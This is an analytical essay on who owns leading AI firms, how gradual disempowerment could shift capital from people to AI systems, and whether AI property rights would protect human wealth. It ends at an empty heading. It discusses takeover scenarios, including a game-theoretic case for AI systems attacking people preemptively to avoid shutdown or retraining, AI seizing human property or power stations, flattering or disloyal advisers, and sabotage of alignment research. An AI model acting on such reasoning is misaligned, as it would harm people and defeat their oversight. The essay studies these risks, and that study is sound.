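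In 2025, an American could not buy shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, directly through a workplace pension, but the sultan of Oman could invest. Within a year, two of the best-known private AI developers had become available to ordinary investors. SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, raised $75 billion in a public offering in the summer of 2026. Anthropic followed on November 19 with an offering of $81.3 billion, which grew to about $93.5 billion when the underwriters bought extra shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected new rules on which companies can join stock indexes, first tested with SpaceX, to help Anthropic and OpenAI too. Such rules matter to people who invest through index funds rather than choosing stocks themselves.

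The listings came late, however. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in a funding round in March 2025 and about $1.1 trillion at the offering price 20 months later. New money accounts for some of that increase, but early investors also made large gains. The venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, a 16-fold gain. For people who bought at the offering price to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth about $18 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

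Index investors shared in some of Anthropic's growth before it listed, because listed companies owned part of it. Amazon and Google together held 28 percent after the listing, so someone who owned a billionth of each company through an index fund also indirectly held about $308 of Anthropic at the offering price. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes as the technology companies' hedges on their own AI work. The stakes also partly hedge those companies' shareholders.

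The listings suggest a limit to the trend that Trammell and Patel describe, but do not refute it. Firms that need hundreds of billions of dollars have a strong reason to sell shares to the public. The access problem would be worse if future AI firms were much cheaper to build.

### Who owns the leading AI firms now

Anthropic's prospectus makes its ownership unusually clear. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two largest stakes from it, and *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the founders' stake. The approximate figures below are based on the amounts sold and the price of $83 a share, and exclude the underwriters' extra purchases.

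| Holder | Part of the shares | Say in general shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| The seven cofounders | 12.6% | 50.1%, through one special share |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 7% | Part of the remaining 49.9% |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies (shares bought at the listing) | About 1.5% | None |
| Employees, venture funds and all others | About half | Part of the remaining 49.9% where the shares carry votes |

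More than 400 venture investors hold stakes in the company, none above 5 percent, and thousands of employees own shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez values each cofounder's holding at about $20 billion. All seven cofounders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. If they keep their pledges, about a tenth of the company will go to charity.

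A charity already holds a large part of OpenAI. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board. Investors and employees hold most of the rest. The foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, or about 0.025 percent of those holdings (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation has spent little so far, and Trammell and Patel predicted that foundations which spend slowly would come to own more of the economy.

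Humans still own 100 percent of the leading AI firms, if foundations' holdings count as human wealth. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose owners include pension savers around the world. Governments also invest through funds such as Singapore's GIC, which has a stake in Anthropic.

Much of the income from AI also goes to companies other than the developers. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have historically earned less from it than the owners of whatever it makes more valuable. For example, people who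 traded goods carried by rail gained more from railways than the railway companies did. Investors who own the whole market are therefore better placed to share in the income from AI than those who pick only AI developers.

### Owners and managers

A share in a company's profits is worth something only if whoever runs the company lets the profits reach the shareholders. Millidge argues that investors have little power over managers even now, because managers know much more about the business and care about it far more than an index investor with a small stake in each of 500 companies. If the managers were AI systems, they would also think faster than the owners and could coordinate better among themselves. People might then still legally own the companies long after they had stopped making the decisions.

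Anthropic's structure shows how far ownership and control can already be separated. Its founders hold a special share through their own company. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote but no claim on profits. General votes elect only three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. Public shareholders have one vote per share, but Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that they cannot outvote the founders.

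Amazon and Google have a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on non-voting shares. Investors will evidently pay a great deal for income they do not control, as long as they trust the law and the people in charge. They have good reason to, because the founders also own ordinary shares and lose money when other shareholders do, and directors can be sued. An AI manager would have no money of its own to lose and no fear of prison, so shareholders would have to rely much more on how its developer had trained it.

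Shareholders have little say in that training. The developers write the instructions that shape an AI system's goals, and a person with a thousand shares cannot make them include paying dividends. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which, according to Axios, must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. That purpose still serves humans, but it means that even a perfectly loyal manager would not have to pay shareholders as much as possible.

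Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper that Davidson criticizes, compares owners who have lost control to the British monarch. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. When its predecessors began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, the king had a real say in what they took and how to spend it. Today the authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch does not decide how the government uses it. Shareholders could end up in a similar position if AI systems collected profits in their name and decided how to reinvest them.

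Another commenter replied that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. By this argument, shareholders would notice the loss of their income and fight over it, and the result would look more like an open AI takeover than a slow decline. But unlike a single king with a great deal to lose, millions of small shareholders might each lose only a little every year and never find it worth fighting over.

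A shareholder can demand dividends and spend them or invest them elsewhere. Even a shareholder who does not understand the business can easily check that the cash has reached a bank account. Checking is harder when the firm reinvests nearly all its profits, as it might during an AI boom, because the shareholder then has only a rising share price to go by. That price depends on other investors believing that the firm will eventually pay out its profits.

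### Can owners trust their AI advisers?

Human owners could hire AI systems to watch the AI managers. Davidson thinks AI-assisted investing would fail only if the AI systems were fairly egregiously misaligned. Competition among advisers should help, since owners can compare results and replace an adviser that does badly. But owners comparing yearly returns would have trouble spotting an adviser that performs well for a decade while moving its clients into companies they will not be able to control. And if most people took advice from a handful of AI models, a flaw in one of them would affect millions of portfolios in the same way, so the errors would not cancel out.

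Zvi's *Dos Capital* lists eight premises behind Trammell and Patel's forecast. Two of the implicit ones are that humans remain the main holders of capital, and that they can make sensible investment decisions when AI systems outthink them. Zvi agrees that all eight together imply extreme inequality among humans, but sees no reason to accept these two. Zvi argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, the systems that someone has told, directly or indirectly, to seek the best returns will earn them and end up with everything.

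That conclusion holds only if self-owned systems have an advantage over equally capable systems that work for people. A system that invests for a human can have the same instruction, and its returns then belong to the human. Kulveit, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, says the AI side will have better information and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. But people with loyal AI advisers would have that information too, so the forecast depends mostly on whether the advisers are loyal.

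AI systems might be disloyal for ordinary commercial reasons. To build the best case against the post's own conclusion, Davidson imagines companies selling AI systems that flatter their users, because users prefer flattery in the short run and the market rewards this. Such a system would not warn its owner that the family was losing its wealth. A minority who insisted on truthful advice could still keep their share of the world's wealth, but Davidson supposes they might start with less than 1 percent of it.

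Even such a small minority could keep the human share well above zero in the long run if truthful advice let its wealth grow as fast as that of the AI owners. Very patient investors could do the same. But a very small group of people would then hold nearly all human wealth.

### Few human owners, or no human owners

Concentration of wealth among a few people and loss of wealth by humans as a whole are different outcomes, and the arguments for one often get used for the other. Private markets, expensive advice and founders' special shares all favor some people over others. None of them moves anything to AI systems. Suppose total capital is 100 in each of these invented cases:

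| | Richest tenth of people | Everyone else | AI systems | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ownership | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Concentration only | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Dilution only | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% |
| Both | 49 | 1 | 50 | 50% |

The human share of output would not measure how well most people were doing. Under dilution with wide ownership, the poorest 90% of people have 15 times as much as they would in an economy that is entirely human-owned but extremely unequal. Even permanent human ownership of AI firms would therefore guarantee an income only to the owners.

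Concentrated ownership can also affect dilution. Large owners have more reason than small ones to watch what AI managers do with their money, and they can afford better advice. A few very large owners could also agree to resist a loss of control more easily than millions of small ones could. But one large owner's mistake can do far more damage. If ten families each owned 9 percent of the world's capital and one left its fortune to an AI system, the human share of capital would fall by 9 percentage points in a day, while the same bequest by one of a billion equal owners would make no visible difference.

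## How is a falling human share linked to gradual disempowerment?

If ten families owned nearly all the world's capital, people would still receive its income and decide how to use it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that even these owners could lose their influence without an AI revolt or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They use "disempowered" to describe people who can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in a meaningful way.

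Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that all three have always needed people to function. A government that starves its workers loses its taxes and its army, and a firm that makes nothing people want loses its customers. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

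### Wages, spending and investment

Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at about 70 percent of GDP and wages at about 60 percent, so people buy most of what the economy produces, and their labor is much of what goes into producing it. In their example, a person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer has earned some too. If AI systems did all that work, the coffee might be cheap, but the buyer would have no wage to pay for it. Restrepo (2025) finds that labor's share of GDP converges to zero once computers can do all economically valuable work.

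Lower wages mean weaker consumer demand. In the invented economy below, total income is always 100. Workers spend everything they earn, while human owners spend a quarter of their income and invest the rest.

| | Today | Wages collapse, people own everything | Wages collapse, AI systems own a third of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Human owners' income | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| AI systems' income | 0 | 0 | 30 |
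| Consumer spending | 70 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Human owners' investment | 30 | 67.5 | 45 |
| Spending and investment by AI owners | 0 | 0 | 30 |

When wages collapse, consumer spending falls by more than half even if AI systems own nothing. Firms then have less reason to compete for ordinary shoppers and more reason to compete for investors' orders, which in an AI boom would be for chips, power stations and data centers. Influence over what the economy makes therefore passes from most people to human owners.

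Human owners may not keep their share of output. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into letting AI systems choose investments and suppliers too. Minimum-wage and safety rules also give employers a reason to prefer AI, since few such rules apply to it. Workers and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so the replacement comes sooner. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations that have no value to anyone.

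The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Dilution of the human share is, by itself, relative disempowerment.

### Taxes, soldiers and lobbyists

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work arguing that this need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. If most revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems did the policing and paperwork, a government would have less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

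The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live on oil or other resource income instead of taxes on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, predicts that states living off AI capital will likewise lose interest in their citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends much of its oil income on public jobs and services. Judging by the Gulf states, a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive such income, but Norway has also continued to need its workers.

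Taxing AI companies and paying the money out to everyone would replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people more dependent on the state. Citizens who once financed the government would live on its payments, which would give the government economic leverage over them.

AI companies could use their growing profits to lobby for looser rules, which would raise their profits further. This could happen even if AI systems owned nothing. But an AI system that owned a company could gain political influence without being able to vote, because American companies are allowed to fund political activity.

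### Culture

Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas on their own, which would remove that limit on harmful ideologies.

Kulveit and colleagues regard Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

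Culture could affect the human share directly if people grew so attached to AI companions that they left them money or voted to let them own property. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how AI already influences individuals. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. In the worrying conversations, for example, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted, or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Such conversations had become more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others. The ratings suggest that a market could reward AI systems that weaken people's judgment, but the study did not measure whether anyone lost money or political influence.

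### What the paper claims about AI ownership

Kulveit and colleagues write little about AI systems owning capital. They say some systems "may even effectively own themselves", and refer to a 2016 blog post about automated companies that form their own economy. They expect AI systems to command a growing share of resources, but do not say whether the systems would own those resources or manage them for someone else. They accept that people might still benefit from growth by owning capital or receiving government payments.

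"Gradual Disempowerment" lists restricting AI ownership of assets among its possible remedies. It predicts that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, because the more value they sacrifice, the more firms will try to evade them. The paper also proposes measuring an AI share of GDP, separate from the shares of labor and capital. This figure could mislead unless statisticians also recorded who received the income, since an AI-run firm's profits may all go to people.

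The paper leaves open how AI systems would acquire property, whether they could save, and how much they would have to own before people lost control.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson mainly criticizes the original paper for not showing why capital would pass from people to AI systems. Without that transfer, the income that workers lose goes to human owners. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users do not want. Everyone could still lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but Davidson guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

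The hardest step to explain is how the people at the top would lose power. Davidson imagines a few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would foresee the loss, and they would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation.

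Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers could have millions of them work on alignment, and systems that were already fairly well aligned would make progress. Systems that secretly sabotaged this research would be seeking power, which is the more familiar danger of AI takeover.

### Kulveit's answers

Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment does not require misalignment if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It would require misalignment only under a far more demanding definition, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagreed, and worried much less about AI systems that obey their developers than about systems that seek power.

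Suppose a hundred companies each tell their own AI system to win customers and lobby for looser rules, and every system obeys perfectly. The companies may still together bring about laws that none of their owners would have chosen. Davidson would answer that the owners could notice this and agree to stop.

Kulveit compares asset owners to the British monarch, in whose name others collect and spend the revenue, and extends the comparison to public offices. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the institution rather than its head, so a president might approve whatever the systems drafted. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward a dictatorship, which citizens and the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals.

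Once people live on assets, they depend more on the state to protect their property and collect taxes for them. Davidson objected that people already depend on the state completely. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. That seems right, and it applies to anyone whose only income comes from property.

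Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about culture. Davidson had argued that if people kept most of the money, their spending would decide which culture flourished. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. In Kulveit's example, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Kulveit's later essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people living among far more capable AI systems to five-year-olds, whose parents can easily change what they want.

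Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. The commenter thought this would not help much, because the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to produce the most clickable posts. Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because no royalist was as witty, but that AI could make wit easy to produce. Even if groups that favored human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-written content, that content might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose it.

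### Do the three systems protect people or undermine them?

Another co-author of the paper objected that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation. This co-author's main worry was that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible would win, not that people would fail to get a basic income. Davidson asked why the economy, state and culture, which serve people reasonably well now, would not help keep one another that way. The co-author thought they could just as easily make one another serve people worse.

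The effect depends on how strongly losses of economic and political influence reinforce each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, measured on some agreed scale. They lose political influence as a result, and new laws then reduce their economic influence by another 5 points. If every later round is half as large as the one before, the total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 points. If each round were a fifth larger than the last, the loss would grow until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality.

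Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the conflict and organized opposition that could slow or reverse it. Jedlička adds that serious conflict could begin before advanced AI arrives, because people may react to the expectation of it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and protests, but they expect these to become less effective as employers stop needing workers and governments get better at surveillance. Both could be right at different times, since people have the most power to resist while others still need their work.

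The co-author also described how leaders could knowingly give up control. Someone might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI system would take over their domain and do as it pleased. Rivals might then have to accept similar deals to keep up. If the domain included property, the deal would be a bequest to an AI system. This is the clearest answer in the exchange to Davidson's question about how humans would lose their capital.

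Davidson countered that the leader could instead hand power to an AI system that represented human interests. But the co-author expects safe AI systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, and so expects competition to discourage people from using safe systems even if researchers knew how to build them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much worse safe systems would perform. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could lead a culture to favor handing power to AI before people had lost their wealth, but saw this mainly as pressure to rely on misaligned AI.

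### What formal models add

Several recent papers have put parts of the argument into equations. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labor income that people receive. That fraction falls to zero when AI does all the work, even if people own every machine, so it cannot show whether humans as a whole have lost anything. The paper concludes that power would pass to those who control AI production, a conclusion that supports Davidson's view.

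Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include ownership explicitly. Without taxes and government payments, human income in their framework is

(1 − z)·(income from physical capital) + wages + (1 − s)·(income from AI software)

where z is the fraction of physical capital, such as computers and robots, that AI systems own, and s is the fraction of software income that they keep. The same terms can stand for foreign owners, because a country's residents lose the same income whether it goes to a foreigner or to an AI system.

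Once AI can do all essential tasks, wages become a negligible part of income. So does income from software, because computers and robots are then the scarce input. The human share therefore approaches 1 − z, the share of hardware that people own. If AI systems kept all the software income but never bought hardware, people would eventually receive nearly all income again.

Growiec and colleagues, however, expect AI systems to accumulate hardware. In what they call a dual economy, AI systems respect human property but own more and more capital, until z approaches 1 and the human share vanishes. They do not derive this outcome from their framework, which deliberately leaves open how much anyone saves. In the human part of the dual economy, human-owned machines are also combined with human minds, perhaps aided by simple AI tools, while the AI part booms. If human owners could hire equally good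 AI systems, as Davidson supposes, their capital need not fall behind.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a loss that requires no AI ownership. AI agents use real resources to produce work that passes the available tests but is not what people wanted. The size of this leak is

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified part) × AI work

where alignment runs from 0 to 1, and the verified part is the fraction of AI work that people can afford to check. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of work, alignment is 0.9, and people can check 60 percent. The leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. If people could check only 20 percent, it would be 8 units, and if alignment also slipped to 0.8, it would be 16.

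The leak reduces what is left for people to consume or invest, although measured GDP may keep rising. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become harder as firms automate the junior jobs where experts used to learn. Firms could have AI systems check one another, but similar systems are likely to miss the same mistakes. The leak disappears if either alignment or checking is perfect, which is consistent with Davidson's view that misalignment matters.

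The loss of skill could become permanent. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people's ability changes as they delegate tasks to AI. In the model, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget as they delegate more. They delegate more when the AI system is better than they are, and social pressure speeds this up. As long as AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, people reach a stable state in which they either keep their skills or depend on AI, and which one they reach depends on where they start. People who have delegated everything cannot recover, because they no longer get any practice.

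None of these models tests the whole argument, because each assumes an answer to a disputed question, such as who owns the hardware or how fast alignment decays.

### Is AI ownership necessary?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without AI systems owning anything. Most people could lose their influence to a few human owners or to a state that no longer needed them. People could also remain the legal owners of every share while AI managers decided how to use the profits. But the richest owners would lose power too only if they lost effective control of their assets, which is a form of AI ownership.

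Legal ownership by AI systems would not by itself disempower people. Foreign investors own more than half of Britain's listed shares by value, but British voters still choose the government that taxes and regulates those companies. If AI systems owned a tenth of the economy under similar rules, they would take income from people, but people would still make the laws. AI systems would be a greater threat than foreign shareholders if they also ran the army, the courts and the tax office.

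AI ownership is best seen as one of several factors that could speed up gradual disempowerment. Unlike diverted computing time, property keeps earning income, which an AI owner could reinvest or spend on lobbying. Even Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any AI-run company, unless there were strong evidence that its AI systems were deeply aligned.

AI ownership would also make the loss harder to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so depending on AI is not enough. A company's owners can dismiss an AI manager whose decisions they dislike, at least while they can still run the business without it. If the AI system owned the company, people would have to buy it out or persuade the state to confiscate its property to regain control, and the courts might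 have to side with the AI system.

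## Would AI systems with property respect human property?

Every human share calculated so far assumes that people keep what they own. If AI systems owned 72 percent of an economy and people owned 28 percent, people would be rich only as long as the AI systems left that 28 percent alone. Some writers think that owning property would give AI systems a reason to uphold property law, which would also protect human wealth.

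*Prefer Law to Values*, a post by Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, made an early case for relying on law. Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Workers would look for a country that valued their skills, while retirees would care more about being safe from theft. Hanson expects people to be in the retirees' position once robots are vastly more capable than humans. People could then live comfortably on their savings, whatever the robots valued, as long as the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. Hanson also notes that natives might fear a large group of newcomers, who could vote to overturn the law or revolt if they were very unhappy.

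### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses the example of Alaska to try to explain why AI systems would keep to the same law as humans. Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterward.

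An AI owner that helped to seize human wealth might become the next target. Even if nobody seized its holdings, it would have less to buy, because others would work and invest less. Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, though war had already caused much of the damage, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

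Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. AI systems could follow such a rule without sharing human values. Assadi doubts that respect for property comes from human nature, because hunter-gatherers forced skilled hunters to give away their meat and sometimes murdered those who were not generous enough. People would not have to produce anything to keep their property, since robbing someone who lives on savings still alarms other savers. But an AI system without property would have nothing to lose by revolting.

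Suppose AI owners could seize all human wealth without a fight and divide it in proportion to what each already had. Suppose also that the seizure would weaken confidence in property, destroying some fraction of the value of everything. If people had owned a share *h* of all wealth, the AI owners' wealth would rise from 1 − *h* to 1, then fall by the fraction destroyed. They would end up worse off if that fraction were larger than *h*.

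| Human share before the seizure | AI owners' wealth is multiplied by | Loss of value that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 28% | 1.39 | 28% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1% |

AI systems' fear that their own property would be taken next would therefore protect people least when those systems owned very little, and people would then have to rely on being able to switch them off. Once AI systems owned nearly everything, even a mild fear of this kind would outweigh what they could gain by jointly seizing the rest. But an AI system acting alone with 0.001 percent of all wealth could become about a thousand times richer by taking the last 1 percent held by humans, so the other owners would have to be willing to stop it.

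### What Assadi's argument needs

Assadi accepts that AI systems would abandon the existing rule if they could gain by switching to another. He considers three alternatives: property for a single superintelligent system, property for systems with superhuman powers of coordination, and property for AI systems only.

A single system that could defeat everyone else would have no reason to avoid alarming other owners. Building such a system would probably require AI to improve its own software at an accelerating pace. In a model by Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and peters out if it is below. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But the estimates of *r* come from years when computing power and data were growing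 too, and neither could grow much during a sudden burst of progress. He therefore puts the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 percent.

Otherwise, Assadi expects AI systems to work alongside people for a long time and arrange their affairs around human property law. They would still depend on that law when human labor became obsolete. His argument, last edited in January 2026, was based partly on how uneven AI skills were. Models that beat most programmers in contests still struggled to book a flight. Models have since become much better at long practical tasks, so this period of cooperation may be shorter than he expected.

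If AI systems could coordinate perfectly, they could rob people and still trust one another. Assadi thinks they will coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they cannot verify each other's strength or commit to future actions. An AI system could not prove its intentions by sharing its code, because neural networks are too hard to interpret. The parties might build a "treaty bot" together, an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

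Assadi adds that better coordination does not necessarily lead to robbery. Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But both are subject to a state that is stronger than Amazon. Human owners would need a similar protector, or enough AI owners who saw an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

As for a rule that only AI systems can own property, Assadi asks why the world would divide into AI systems and people rather than into mixed groups. He thinks people could create that division themselves by denying AI systems rights. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, Haiti's first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of all the French in Haiti.

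### Did conquerors respect property?

Conquerors have often taken less than they could. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Nineteenth-century Tasmania is the clearest case he finds of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. The sea had cut the Tasmanians off for about 12,000 years, and they had lost most of their technology. They had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and sent the rest to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

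The Cherokees are a harder case for his argument. President Jefferson's policy encouraged them to take up modern farming, which would reduce their need for land, and Assadi says the policy worked well. President Jackson's government took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the Indian Wars grew worse. But he does not claim that the seizure made white Americans fear for their own farms, and his theory depends on that kind of fear.

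American slavery raises the same problem. For generations, the law protected white owners' property while treating enslaved people as property, and planters kept investing. A society can evidently rob one group without frightening the rest if everyone can see who is in that group. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar objection, noting that humans did not respect the property of dodos and did not always respect that of people from other cultures. Assadi responds that animals cannot negotiate with us, whereas people can talk to AI systems. But the Cherokees could also negotiate and had signed treaties, and they still lost their land.

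People and AI systems would be even easier to tell apart, but seizing only people's property would be harder if the two groups' finances were mixed. For instance, if AI systems had lent money to human-owned companies, seizing those companies might wipe out the AI lenders as well. How far AI ownership protects people may therefore depend less on how much AI systems own than on whether they would lose money when people did.

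### A model of war and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It models a two-player conflict between humans and AI systems. The AI systems have partly different goals from humans and can predict what humans will do. They are strong enough to do serious harm, but not strong enough to fight a war without losses.

Under current law, an AI system belongs to its developer, which gains by switching off or retraining any system that does not fully serve it. If the system resisted, the police and the courts would take the developer's side. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to disempower people before they can respond. Salib and Goldstein use these invented payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters:

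| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

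A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. A ban on deleting AI systems would be fragile, because it only moves value from people to AI systems. Suppose a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AI systems. They would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. People would also be tempted to repeal the ban later.

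Small contracts work better because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. AI systems would also need property rights to keep their earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them or their property.

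The result depends on how much each side values future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side valued every trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would yield more. Frequent trade would make peace much more attractive. With 10,000 trades a year and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the series would be worth about 600,000.

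Peace would still not be guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant these rights before AI systems become dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to trade. They also cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. AI systems might not respond to owning assets in the same way.

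### Where the two arguments part

Trade in the model continues only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein say AI systems might buy resources from people at first, but peace would later depend on human labor. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it were short of energy, it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Comparative advantage could keep AI systems paying for human labor even after they surpassed people at everything, though perhaps at very low wages.

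Assadi's argument does not need human labor. It needs several AI owners that might turn on one another, whereas Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and think this may be realistic for the first AGI. Each argument therefore covers a case that the other leaves out:

| | AI systems still want human labor | Human labor is worthless to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Many AI systems with separate interests** | Both arguments apply | Only Assadi's applies |
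| **One AI system, or many that act as one** | Only Salib and Goldstein's applies | Neither applies |

After full automation, human owners would probably have to rely on Assadi's argument. If a single AI system also came to dominate, they could not rely on either argument.

Salib and Goldstein take the AI systems' goals as given, but Assadi expects property rights to improve them. If AI systems could keep their wages, a developer would recover its costs only by training systems that wanted to pay it back. These repayments would also return some of the income to human shareholders. But a system trained to repay its developer might not care about anyone else's property.

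### Taxes instead of theft

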